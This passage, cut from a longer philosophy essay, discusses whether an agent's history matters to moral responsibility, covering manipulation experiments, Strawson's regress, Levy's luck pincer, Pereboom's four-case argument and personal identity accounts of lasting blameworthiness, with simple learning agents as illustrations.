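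A historicist can answer that Suzie Normal has had years to question and change her values, while Suzie Instant may have to act within a minute of her creation. This is a real difference, and it may seem unfair to blame Suzie Instant for values she has had no time to examine. But she seems to remember examining them, she knows as well as her twin why cruelty is wrong, and she can stop and think now. If she is cruel anyway, it is not obvious why having had those years would make her more blameworthy.

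In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), McKenna argues that historical compatibilists have not discredited rivals such as Frankfurt, so the present-state view remains a serious option. Although he is one of the view's best defenders, he did not claim to have refuted historicism or think the arguments compelled anyone to hold the present-state view. He later developed a historical theory of his own in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016).

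### Requiring a good past and forbidding a bad one

Historicists can avoid some of the trouble with instant agents if, like Mele, they only rule out a bad history instead of requiring a good one, because instant agents have no history at all.

McKenna's discussion of Mele's work, *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, suggests a position in between, on which a developed agent would need a history that is free of certain things. This differs slightly from Mele's condition, which an agent with no history could meet, just as someone who has never rented has never had a bad landlord.

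The table compares these positions with a stronger requirement, that agents have learned the values they act on. It uses the simplest version of each and shows which agents could be responsible, assuming they all have the same values and capacities when they act.

| What responsibility requires | Ann | Beth after brainwashing | Instant duplicate of Ann | Someone with the same values from birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
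| Having learned one's values | Yes | No | No | No |
| A past without such manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No such manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the right present state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the requirement in the top row makes learning necessary. Requiring only that the agent was not manipulated preserves the verdict that Beth is not responsible, but someone who has learned nothing can meet that requirement. McKenna's intermediate position requires the agent to have a past, but not to have learned anything in it. Historicists who want learning itself to matter must therefore either accept that Ann's instant duplicate is not responsible or follow Davidson and deny that the duplicate has Ann's values at all.

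They could also limit the claim to some agents. McKenna proposes combining Mele's condition for developed agents with a non-historical theory for those just starting out, such as toddlers. A toddler's learning would still matter, but only because it gave her the capacities she has now.

In *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, Vargas (2006) concludes that history matters sometimes, but less often than we might think. To hold a drunk driver responsible, for example, we have to look back to his decision to drink, but a present-state theorist can still judge that decision by the state he was in when he made it. Manipulation is a better test of the present-state view, because a manipulated person can have full control when she acts.

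### What people respond to in manipulation cases

Much of the support for historicism comes from the intuition that manipulated people are not responsible. But people may have this intuition because of the agent's history, the damage they suppose that history has done, or the manipulator. Several experiments have tried to separate these explanations.

Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who hates Mrs. White, thinks calmly about what to do, kills her and wholeheartedly endorses having done it. Half of them read that Dr. Z took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly used teaching and rewards to make him want Mrs. White dead. The other half read that another family adopted Bill, who came to hate Mrs. White by chance and turned out just as Dr. Z had planned. Among those who read that Dr. Z had not interfered, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with only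 36% of those who read that he had.

Dr. Z trained Bill with rewards, so Bill learned his desire to kill. If people excuse Bill because of his history, their reason can't be that he didn't learn the desire.

But many readers doubted that Bill was the same in both versions. They thought that Dr. Z had kept him ignorant, or that the killing did not reflect who Bill was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these two beliefs accounted for 82% of the effect of manipulation, and the rest was not statistically significant. He then gave 120 more people the Dr. Z version with an added paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and had core values that permitted killing her. This time, 66% agreed that Bill acted of his own free will. Describing Bill's present state more fully recovered just over half of the lost agreement, even though what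 Dr. Z had done was the same.

Björnsson objected to the wording of Sripada's questions in *Outsourcing the deep self* (2016). One statement about Bill's real desires added that he killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to. A participant might agree because of Dr. Z's role, whatever she thought about Bill's mind. Björnsson removed such references and recruited 361 people, 301 of whom passed his checks. This time, 43% of the effect of manipulation did not go through beliefs about ignorance or the deep self. His comparison of statistical models also suggested that people first doubt Bill's freedom and then infer that he didn't really want to kill.

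Björnsson takes this as evidence that people are implicitly incompatibilists. That would not necessarily help historicism, because if Bill is excused on the grounds that factors outside his control ultimately explain the killing, anyone with an ordinary upbringing might be excused for the same reason.

Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, defends Sripada's explanation. His simulations show that imperfect measurement can make manipulation seem to have a separate effect even when beliefs about the deep self fully explain its effect. He also derived the new prediction that manipulation should reduce Bill's perceived responsibility less when he saves Mrs. White than when he kills her, because people find it easier to believe that someone is good deep down than that he is bad deep down. Cova's pilot study supported this prediction. The result favours the deep-self explanation,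 because a theory based only on whether Dr. Z had shaped Bill's values would give no reason to expect a difference.

### The manipulator's intentions

People may also be responding to the manipulator's intentions. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), told 78 people about hungry workers who raid a village and kill innocent people after their government destroys food stores. In one version, the government did this to provoke the attack, and in the other it was an accident. The workers knew nothing about the government's intentions, so they faced the same situation in the same frame of mind in both versions, but people blamed them less when the government had planned the attack.

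In a second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted the workers to attack a particular village. People blamed the workers slightly less if they attacked that village than if they attacked a different one, but blamed the government about equally either way. Further studies suggested that when an attack goes according to plan, people are more inclined to think the government *made* the workers do it.

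*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* contrasts theories that excuse manipulated agents because of facts about the manipulator with "bypassing" views, such as Mele's, which excuse an agent whose new attitudes bypassed her control. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested both ideas in seven experiments, each with 480 people and six stories. In one story, a tourist drops something from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man named Cedric.

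It made no detectable difference to the businessman's responsibility whether a person or an animal had started the chain of events, whether the tourist dropped the object deliberately, or whether the tourist merely foresaw what the businessman would do. It made some difference if the tourist intended the businessman's action or Cedric's death. Bypassing, in which the tourist dropped in a drug that made the businessman want to kill, had by far the largest effect in this series.

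The table gives average ratings of blame or responsibility on seven-point scales. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. We can calculate d for Björnsson and for Murray and Lombrozo from their published statistics. The rows for Murray and Lombrozo cover the 240 people in each experiment who read that the businessman meant to kill Cedric.

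| Study | What the two versions compare | Average ratings | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björnsson | Dr. Z shaped Bill, or did not | 5.1 and 6.6 | 1.50 |
| Phillips and Shaw | Government caused the shortage on purpose, or by accident | 4.35 and 5.32 | 0.62 |
| Phillips and Shaw | Workers attacked the intended village, or another | 3.89 and 4.27 | 0.22 |
| Murray and Lombrozo | Tourist intended the businessman's action, or only foresaw it | 5.47 and 5.83 | 0.24 |
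| Murray and Lombrozo | Tourist intended Cedric's death, or only foresaw it | 4.87 and 5.44 | 0.35 |
| Murray and Lombrozo | Tourist used a mind-altering drug, or only a nut | 3.63 and 5.42 | 1.17 |

The two businessmen differed in their present states as well as their histories, so the bypassing result supports historicism less than it seems to. The drug made one of them desperate to kill, while the other would rather kill someone than be scalded by coffee. A present-state theorist can say that people excused the first man because of what the drug had done to his mind, not because of where his desire came from.

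Murray and Lombrozo also report a 2013 study in which Adam Feltz found that a brain tumour reduced people's judgements of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. This suggests that part of the sympathy for Beth comes from disapproval of the dean, but it does not refute Mele's prediction about the tumour, since people might still excuse the patient to some extent.

Experiments like these can weaken an argument that relies on an intuition. If people excuse Bill because they imagine that he is ignorant or divided against himself, their verdict isn't evidence about someone who is neither. But the experiments can't show that people are right to excuse anyone. This is especially clear in the workers' case, because few philosophers on either side would say that a stranger's secret plan changes how much blame a killer deserves. The studies also don't compare a person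 who learned her values with an exact duplicate who has no past, the comparison on which historicists and present-state theorists most clearly disagree.

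## The view that no history can make an agent responsible

Historicists and present-state theorists disagree about Beth, but both can hold Ann responsible for her long evenings at the office. Other philosophers think nobody is responsible for anything, and many of them give our histories as the reason. They argue that Ann's genes, parents and teachers gave her a character before she had any say in it, and that any changes she later made to it depended on the character she already had.

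These sceptics reject a particular kind of responsibility, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls *basic desert*. According to his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), someone who is responsible in this sense deserves blame just because she did something she understood to be wrong, not because blaming her would do any good. A sceptic can therefore agree that the commuter's shove was his own doing, ask him to justify it and try to stop him from doing it again, while denying that he deserves blame for it.

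### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives the best-known argument for this view. He intends it to work whether or not determinism is true:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, including what you want and value.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are mentally, at least in some respects.
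3. To be truly responsible for that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, and your choice must have succeeded.
4. You can't make such a choice for reasons unless you already have some values or preferences to choose by. Call these P1.
5. You must then be truly responsible for having P1, so you must have chosen P1 too.
6. To choose P1, you needed still earlier principles, P2, and so on without end.
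7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

By "true" responsibility, Strawson means the kind that would make sense of the idea that someone could justly suffer in hell for ever. If he is right that no one has it, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the colour of their hair. He thinks atheists can believe in this kind of responsibility too, and that everyday choices make us believe in it. Suppose you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake when you notice someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. What you do next seems entirely up to you.

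Strawson also gives a shorter version of the argument. Heredity and early experience made you what you were at first. You can try to change, but what you try and how well you succeed depend on what heredity and experience have already made you. Random events may also shape you, but you aren't responsible for those either. Strawson allows that people change themselves, but he denies that they can do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the result.

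The regress is easy to see in a learning agent, because we can list everything it starts with. In the invasion game, the attacker's behaviour determines which of a new defender's random moves earn rewards. The defender's designers chose its starting weights, learning rule, forgetting rate and reward size. They could let it adjust its own forgetting rate, but it would need a second rule to do that, and it would not have chosen that rule either. If it could revise the second rule, it would need a third. The defender never consciously chooses anything, so it fails Strawson's test. People do choose, but on his view they have the same problem, because they too must start with principles they did not choose.

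Robert Kane's self-forming actions are supposed to stop the regress, since a person's character doesn't guarantee how those actions turn out. Strawson asks why someone isn't merely lucky if her undetermined efforts happen to improve her character. Kane can reply that she was trying to do what she did, but Strawson will then ask where her reasons for trying came from.

### Is self-creation too much to ask?

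This view depends on the claim that we can be responsible for an action only if we are responsible for the part of ourselves that explains it. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, points out that Strawson offers little support for this claim beyond saying that ordinary thought implicitly contains it. But ordinary thought also contains the opposite idea. If a man stops to help a beggar because he had a good upbringing, we praise him even though he did not choose his upbringing.

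Hartman also argues that the requirement is too strong to be part of common sense. Even someone with an infinite past could not meet it, because she would need a first act that made her responsible for herself, and that act would require her to be responsible for herself already. He concludes that Strawson has either set an implausible requirement for the responsibility we believe in or refuted a kind of responsibility that nobody believed in.

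Strawson could answer the second charge by citing his list of people who say that we make ourselves, which includes Kant, Sartre and a British education minister who thought that each of us chooses, while growing up, whether to be good or bad. But choosing to be good is much less demanding than choosing every principle by which one made that choice. The list shows that people believe in some form of self-creation, but not necessarily the form that leads to an infinite regress.

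Even if responsibility requires control over an action, it also doesn't follow that we must control everything that contributes to it. The commuter could not have shoved anyone without the sun, for example, and he had no control over the sun. Strawson requires responsibility only for the mental features that explain the act, but we still need a reason to think that control over an act requires control over those features.

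Suppose that responsibility comes in degrees, and that we can never be more responsible for an act than for the character behind it, or more responsible for our character than for the earlier acts that formed it. A child starts with no responsibility for her character, so she would never acquire any. But Hartman thinks we can be more responsible for an act than for the character behind it. In his view, a child can become a little responsible as soon as she has the right capacities, such as understanding and responding to reasons, even if she isn't responsible for having them.

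Alfred Mele's example of Tony, a four-year-old, shows how this might happen. Tony wants to snatch a toy from his younger sister. He remembers her screaming and his father scolding him when he did this before. For the first time he thinks about whether to do it, and he decides not to. His father sees this and praises him, believing he really deserves some credit. Cyr uses this example in *Moral Responsibility, Luck, and Compatibilism* to argue that an agent can be slightly responsible for an act even if he owes his whole character to luck. As Tony makes more such decisions, he can become more responsible for the kind of person he is.

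Tony has learned from experience, but that alone doesn't explain why he deserves credit, since a defender that learned to avoid a move because it failed would deserve none. Tony can also understand that his sister's screaming is a reason to leave the toy alone. Strawson will say that Tony didn't give himself this ability or his wish to avoid a scolding. That is true, but it refutes Cyr and Hartman only if we already accept that responsibility can't begin in someone who isn't responsible for himself.

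### Levy's luck pincer

Neil Levy attacks this idea of gradual growth without relying on Strawson's regress. He argues in *Luck and history-sensitive compatibilism* (2009) that the choices by which people are supposed to take responsibility for their characters are themselves subject to luck. *Constitutive luck* is luck in the traits that make you the person you are. *Present luck* is luck at or around the moment of choice, such as your mood or which considerations happen to come to mind. Levy's argument, which he calls the *luck pincer*, runs as follows:

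1. You didn't choose the character you started with, so having it is a matter of constitutive luck.
2. You might try to take responsibility for it by endorsing some traits and changing others.
3. If your existing character settles how you do this, the result still reflects your constitutive luck.
4. If your character does not settle it, present luck makes the difference.
5. Neither kind of luck can make you responsible, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Levy, "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck".

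Van Inwagen's replay argument concerns luck in a single undetermined act, but Levy's argument covers a whole life and applies in a deterministic world too. Even in such a world, your attention might easily have wandered at a crucial moment if something small had been different.

Projective simulation can show how luck shapes character. Suppose a new cat likes the desk and the floor equally, so that jumping and staying always earn a reward of 1, and it never forgets. Its first choice is random. If it jumps, its weights become 2 for jumping and 1 for staying, so it will probably jump again. The rules imply that its chance of jumping eventually settles at some value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. About a tenth of such cats will end up jumping more than 90% of the time, and another tenth less than 10%, although they all started out the same in identical rooms. Jumping in the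 first round raises a cat's chance of ending up with a preference for the desk from 1/2 to 3/4, and jumping in nine of the first ten rounds raises it to over 99%. From then on, the cat's behaviour mostly expresses a character that came from a few random choices.

If only the desk earns a reward, every cat will end up jumping almost every time. The cat's surroundings then correct its early luck, although living in that room is still a matter of luck. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that luck tends to even out over a life, as a small head start does in a marathon. Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, replies that small advantages often grow instead. About 40% of professional hockey players have birthdays in the first three months of the year and only 10% in the last three. Youth leagues group children by calendar year, so the oldest in each group are slightly bigger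 and stronger, and they get rewards and encouragement that make them better still. Both patterns are possible. Judging by the two rooms, early luck fades when feedback favours one outcome wherever an agent starts, and it grows when feedback favours whatever the agent is already doing.

Bruce Waller uses a similar example to argue for scepticism. The twins Betty and Benji are both afraid of the basement, but they respond to the fear slightly differently. Betty grows up to be a civil rights campaigner and Benji becomes a racist. Waller thinks it is unfair to praise her and blame him if this large difference goes back to a tiny one that neither twin chose. Cyr replies that Benji had many chances to think about what he was becoming and confirmed some of his traits each time, so his racism isn't wholly a matter of luck. Levy can ask whether Benji's character or chance settled the outcome on each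 occasion.

Cyr has an answer for some of them. In one case, Charles, who loves dogs, hears one yelp on his way home. He decides that he wants to be someone who helps dogs in trouble, and he goes to look for the dog. His love of dogs is so strong that he would have decided the same way in almost any mood, so present luck doesn't explain his choice. But constitutive luck may explain why he loves dogs so much. Cyr accepts this, but he replies that responsibility comes in degrees and that constitutive luck reduces a person's control without removing it.

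His example of Tony's duplicate makes that hard to accept. Anthony is exactly like Tony now, but he has already chosen several times to be kind to his sister. Cyr thinks Anthony has more control when he leaves the toy alone. But the screening-off argument implies that two boys in the same state have the same control, so Anthony's past could make him more responsible only in some other way.

### Do the luck premises hold?

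In 2019 Levy wrote that constitutive luck undermines responsibility directly, not by reducing control, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pincer as an argument about control. A woman from a family of thieves can have full control when she steals a wallet, but he thinks she isn't responsible because she was unlucky to become someone who steals. He admits that, to explain why luck removes responsibility, he can only point to clear cases and common intuitions.

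This makes the definition of luck important. Levy counts an event as lucky for someone if it matters to her, she lacks direct control over it, and it could easily have failed to happen. He also counts a lasting trait as lucky if it is significant, outside her direct control, and uncommon among the relevant group of people.

Hill, in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, argues that some morally important acts involve neither kind of luck. In his example, Smith is alone with an injured stranger, has a phone and calls an ambulance. Smith has direct control over making the call, and almost any morally competent person would make it. The empathy and moral understanding behind his decision are too common to count as lucky. Levy had already responded to a similar example from Hartman by arguing that an agent deserves no praise if enough people would do the same. Hill sees no reason to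 accept this, and it does seem odd that Smith would deserve more credit if other people were worse.

But Hill's example is less helpful for blame. The temperament behind a murder is usually uncommon and matters a great deal to the person who has it, so Levy can often count it as bad luck. To deal with such cases, Hill must also show that someone can be responsible despite luck. In one of his examples, Ginny gives a large sum to charity after passing an advertisement, but she would have given nothing in 30% of the situations she might easily have been in. Neil gives just as much and would have done so in 95% of such situations. We might praise Ginny a little less than Neil, but Hill sees no reason to deny her all credit, since she gave because she wanted people to have clean water.

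Hill treats constitutive luck in the same way. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen was lucky to have an exceptional memory, but he became a great player partly through years of work, and his strongest opponents have exceptional memories too. His success is therefore only partly lucky. A sceptic will say that his willingness to work was also luck. Hill thinks this objection leads back to the old problem of whether anyone can be free when earlier events shape everything they do, and that calling those events luck adds nothing.

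Sceptics also appeal to fairness, arguing that people can't deserve different treatment because of a difference that is only a matter of luck. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, considers two judges who would both take a bribe, only one of whom receives an offer. We can blame that judge more and still apply the same rule to both, that people are to blame only for what they actually do. If luck could make no difference, we would have to blame the other judge equally for a bribe that nobody offered him. This shows that treating the judges differently need not be arbitrary, but it leaves open whether either of them deserves blame.

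### Plum's four histories

Pereboom approaches the question through manipulation. In his book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons in four different stories. Each time he thinks about what to do, wants to act on the desire that moves him, and has a general ability to control his behaviour by moral reasons. No irresistible urge drives him. He therefore meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed. The stories differ in what makes him reason so selfishly:

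1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which puts his brain into a state that guarantees he will reason selfishly and decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and would do so on this occasion.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way, and finished before he was able to resist or change the training.
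4. Plum grew up in the ordinary way in a deterministic world, and his genes and surroundings guaranteed that he would reason this way.

Pereboom expects us to say that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first story. He then challenges compatibilists to find a difference between any two neighbouring stories that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. A longer delay between the programming and the murder doesn't seem to matter, nor does replacing the scientists with a community, or the community with causes that involve no intention. If there is no such difference, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth story, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every story. He uses separate arguments about luck to show that indeterminism wouldn't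 give us the control we need to be responsible.

The third story is especially relevant to learning agents because in it Plum learned to be selfish. If his training excuses him, then an agent is not responsible just because it learned its values.

Philosophers call a reply *soft-line* if it finds a relevant difference between the stories. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct interference with Plum's deliberation stops it from being an exercise of intentional agency. That would be a relevant difference between the first story and the last. But Pereboom could start with the second story, in which the neuroscientists finished their work long before Plum deliberates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that soft-line replies face a general difficulty, because a critic can often revise the manipulation story to include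 whatever was missing.

Mele's historical condition doesn't help much here, because it covers only people whose values manipulators have replaced, and the programmed Plum never had other values to replace. As he grew up, he may even have come to see himself as a fair target of blame, as Fischer and Ravizza require. Historicists who rely on these conditions may therefore have to accept that he could be responsible.

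Michael McKenna, who used instant agents to defend the present-state view, gives a *hard-line* reply. He accepts for the sake of argument that the stories don't differ in any way that matters, but denies that Plum clearly lacks responsibility in the first one. He starts instead with the ordinary Plum. Unless we already think determinism rules out responsibility, it isn't obvious that this Plum deserves no blame. If nothing relevant changes as we go back through the stories, it isn't obvious in the first one either. *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011) describes McKenna's version as a six-case argument intended to produce a stalemate.

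The drawback is that many people find it very hard to blame Plum once they know about the button. But they may be less reluctant to blame someone who was manipulated through upbringing, since most of Sripada's readers thought that Bill killed of his own free will once they knew more about his mind. Pereboom's argument works only if we are surer about manipulated people than about ordinary ones, and it isn't clear that we are, at least in the third story.

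### How an offender's past changes blame

Learning about someone's past can *mitigate* blame, so that they deserve less of it, or *exempt* them from blame altogether. Sceptics need a reason to exempt everyone, not just to blame some people less.

The philosopher Susan Wolf raises this issue with the example of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He spends his childhood watching his father at work, takes him as a role model and grows up to send people to torture chambers on a whim. Wolf thought it doubtful at best that JoJo is responsible. But Hartman reports that when David Faraci and David Shoemaker asked people about JoJo, most thought that his upbringing reduced his blame without removing it.

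This gives Strawson some support, since people seem to care how JoJo became what he is. But they treat his past as a reason to blame him less, while Strawson's argument implies that they shouldn't blame him at all.

Hartman suggests that the regress seems convincing because we generalise from people like JoJo. Systematic conditioning or severe abuse can damage someone's ability to see moral reasons and act on them. Other constitutive luck does no such damage. Some of it gives us the ability to respond to reasons, and much of it only gives us harmless tastes, such as a liking for green curry. On this view, the commuter's unchosen impatience wouldn't excuse his shove unless it left him unable to take other passengers into account.

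Hartman accepts that explaining why an idea is attractive does not prove it false. The luck that makes someone capable of responsibility in one way might still rule it out in another. Strawson can also explain why people still blame JoJo, since he thinks our belief in true responsibility is so deep that even people who accept his argument keep it.

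## Whether responsibility survives when the agent changes

Suppose the sceptics are wrong and the commuter did deserve some blame for shoving his way to a seat. The woman he pushed fell and broke her wrist. Over the next year he learns to wait his turn and loses the impatience that led him to shove her. He also forgets that morning, and no reminder could bring it back. Then the woman recognises him at the bus stop. Is he still to blame for pushing her?

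In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018), Khoury and Matheson distinguish *synchronic* blameworthiness, how much someone is to blame for an act when he does it, from *diachronic* blameworthiness, how much he is to blame for it later. Historicists and present-state theorists disagree about synchronic blameworthiness, and neither view determines how much someone is to blame later.

Even on the present-state view, later blame depends on the past. If lightning had created a duplicate of the commuter just after the shove, as it created Swampman, the duplicate would be just as impatient and would seem to remember pushing her, but he pushed nobody. Something has to link the person we blame to the act. An unchanged internal state can't be that link for an agent that learns, because learning changes its state.

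### Locke on memory and accountability

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke proposed that consciousness makes someone the same person over time. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. A person's identity extends as far back as his consciousness of past actions. Locke distinguished the person from the *man*, the living human animal. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and kept its consciousness of the prince's life, the result would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done. The neighbours would still take him for the same man as the cobbler.

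Locke called "person" a *forensic* term, one used to assign actions and their merit. He thought that punishing a man for something he could have no consciousness of having done would be no different from creating him miserable. On this view, the commuter at the bus stop is the same man who shoved, but the shove doesn't belong to the person he now is. If he remembers buying his ticket that morning, he is accountable for that but not for the shove a minute later.

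Locke noted that courts punish people for what they did when drunk, even if they remember none of it. He explained that a court can prove the act but can't tell whether the person has really forgotten it. He thought it might be reasonable to think that on Judgement Day, when no one can hide anything, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

Most philosophers who followed Locke asked what makes someone the same person, then applied the answer to responsibility. Monton argues for the reverse order, in which facts about responsibility ground facts about personal identity. If he is right, we can't use identity to find out whether the commuter is still responsible, because we would have to settle the question of responsibility before the question of identity.

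### Butler's circle and Reid's officer

Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that Locke's account is circular. I can remember only my own experiences, so a memory can show that I am the person who did something, but it can't make me that person. Suppose the commuter seems to remember the shove. To count this as a real memory, we have to assume he was the one who shoved, which is what the memory was supposed to establish.

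The usual reply, from Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit, replaces memory with *quasi-memory*. I have a quasi-memory of an experience if somebody had that experience and it caused my apparent memory in the right way. That person need not have been me, so the definition avoids the circle. But this means that one quasi-memory isn't enough for identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) gives the example of someone who receives another person's memory of walking through the snow in Antarctica but doesn't become that person.

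Thomas Reid's objection of 1785 concerns forgetting. A boy of ten steals apples from an orchard. At forty he is a brave officer who captures an enemy standard and remembers the apples. At eighty he is a general who remembers the standard but has forgotten the apples. On Locke's account:

1. The general is the officer, because he remembers capturing the standard.
2. The officer is the boy, because he remembers stealing the apples.
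3. The general is therefore the boy, because identity is *transitive*: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.
4. But the general is not the boy, because he can't remember stealing the apples.

Later followers of Locke removed the contradiction by dropping the requirement of direct memory. The general is the same person as the boy if a chain of overlapping memories connects them, and the officer supplies the middle link. They added other links, such as intentions later carried out, lasting beliefs and desires, and similarities of character, so that a person can survive amnesia.

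Reid also objected that consciousness changes from moment to moment, so if identity consisted in consciousness, nobody would be the same person for long enough to be responsible for anything. The same objection would apply to Briegel and Müller's learning agent, whose situation hardly ever repeats. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Reid misread Locke. Two moments can belong to one person because of how they are related, even if the states of mind at those moments are quite different. An agent can therefore change with every experience and remain one agent, provided its later states are connected to its earlier ones in the right way.

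### Connectedness, continuity and desert

Parfit called direct psychological links *connectedness* and chains of them *continuity*. Connectedness comes in degrees, since a person may share many or few memories, aims and traits with who they were ten years ago. It is *strong* if the person has at least half as many direct links from one day to the next as nearly everyone actually has. Continuity requires only an unbroken chain of strong connectedness.

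Psychological continuity can persist after almost all direct connections are gone. Suppose someone loses 1% of his remaining distinctive memories, aims and traits every day and never regains any. Each day is strongly connected to the next, so he remains fully continuous with his earlier self. But the share that survives after t days is 0.99^t, which falls to half after 69 days and to 2.6% after a year.

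In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that a convict may deserve less punishment if he is now only weakly connected, psychologically, to himself at the time of the crime, and perhaps none if the connection is very weak. One of his examples is a man of ninety who deservedly holds the Nobel Peace Prize and confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl.

Parfit did not claim to have proved this. Someone might instead hold that desert requires a deeper fact about identity, such as a soul that stays the same, and conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment if no such fact exists. He thought a reasonable person could accept or reject either position.

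### Stories and plans

On these accounts, an agent's history is a series of causes and effects, some of which preserve more than others. Marya Schechtman and Christine Korsgaard both thought that something more unifies a life.

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Schechtman argued that to understand responsibility, we should ask what makes an action, experience or trait someone's own. She thought philosophers had been wrong to ask instead what makes a person at one time the same individual as a person at another. In her view, an action, experience or trait is someone's own when it has a place in the story by which he makes sense of his life. A reformed commuter who remembers the shove might say that he used to treat other passengers as obstacles, that he hurt someone, and that he has been ashamed of it since. The shove is then still his own, although he would never do it again.

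The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several problems for the narrative view. A person may have a unified life without telling himself any story about it. Some stories are also false, and if we correct them to match what really happened, then the actual events seem to unify the life and the story only describes them. A person also has to persist through the events before he can gather them into a story, so the view still needs an account of numerical identity. The commuter's case adds another problem. The shove isn't in his story because he has forgotten it, but he could add it as soon as the woman tells him about it, and it would be strange if he became responsible by listening to her.

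Korsgaard replied to Parfit in 1989 from the point of view of someone deciding what to do. A person has one body, so even if he wants incompatible things, he has to settle on one of them. Most of what he chooses also takes time. He can't train as a nurse, or even catch a bus, without treating whoever will be there at the end as himself. Korsgaard concluded that someone who acts can't make clear sense of himself as existing only in the present.

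This explains why an agent can't regard its life as a string of separate moments, but it is easier to apply to the future than to the past. The commuter must treat the man who gets off the bus as himself, or he would have no reason to get on. But he can make his present plans without treating last year's shove as his own. Korsgaard could say that he is still leading the life in which he shoved someone, with the same job and debts, and that he can't accept those as his and disown the rest. That gives him a good reason to accept some obligations from his past, though accepting an obligation is different from deserving blame.

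### Responsibility without identity

The philosopher David Shoemaker denied in "Responsibility Without Identity" (2012) that responsibility for a past act requires numerical identity with whoever did it. He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that sets out the main reasons for doubting this requirement.

One argument that responsibility doesn't require identity involves a person who divides. X robs a bank, and a surgeon then transplants each half of his brain into a different body. The two survivors, Y and Z, both seem to remember the robbery, are still thrilled by the getaway and mean to spend the money. They are two people, so they can't both be X, and neither has a better claim than the other. If responsibility required identity, neither would be responsible for the robbery. It seems more reasonable to hold both responsible.

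Some philosophers defend the requirement by saying that Y and Z both existed from the beginning and shared a body until the surgery. But then the number of people who robbed the bank depends on whether X later cancels the surgery.

Psychological continuity doesn't seem to be the right link either. Suppose a brain tumour gradually turns the immoral Johann into Sebastian, whose psychology is completely different. Because the change is gradual, the two are psychologically continuous, yet it is hard to believe that Johann's acts still belong to Sebastian. Conversely, if an injury destroys someone's psychological continuity but leaves intact the central part of her character that led her to act, we might still say the act is hers. Shoemaker concludes that responsibility requires *ownership* of the act, and that ownership depends on how the act is related to what the person is like, whether or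 not she is numerically identical to whoever did it. He also thinks different kinds of responsibility may require different relations between person and act.

*Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that our ordinary practices already allow someone to be responsible for an act he did not perform, though the idea may still sound absurd. It also argues that we could be responsible for past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds. Blomberg observes that many people accept that one agent can, in a sense, be to blame for what another freely does. But he adds that if I am to blame for your act, your bad attitudes can't be the direct ground of my blame. The two bank robbers meet this condition because each has inherited X's attitudes and now holds them himself, whereas Sebastian has inherited none of Johann's.

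Owning a past action, however, takes more than resembling the person who did it. Thousands of people may be as impatient as the commuter was, but none of them shoved this woman. The attitudes must have continued from the person who acted, so ownership still requires a history. But that history has to preserve something, and the commuter has kept neither his memory of the shove nor the impatience behind it.

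### Whether blameworthiness is forever

Khoury and Matheson argue against the common assumption that someone who is to blame for an act always remains equally to blame for it. They think part of its appeal comes from confusing having been blameworthy with still being blameworthy. It will always be true that the commuter was blameworthy on the morning of the shove, but it doesn't follow that he will always be blameworthy, just as someone who was a fast swimmer at twenty may not be one at eighty.

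Khoury and Matheson's main example is Leon, a ruthless conquistador who at thirty drinks from a well that lets people live for more than 500 years. He massacres an island's inhabitants. His character then changes slowly, as everyone's does, until at 530 he is psychologically exactly like a moral saint and has no memory of the massacre. He is still the same person on both of the leading accounts of personal identity, because he is the same living organism and an unbroken psychological chain connects him to the killer. Khoury and Matheson think that he is nevertheless not to blame, because to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to him, and nothing remains in Leon of what led to the massacre.

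They propose that blameworthiness depends on how much of the relevant psychology survives. If d is how blameworthy someone was when he acted, and c is the share of the relevant connections that remain, then his blameworthiness now is

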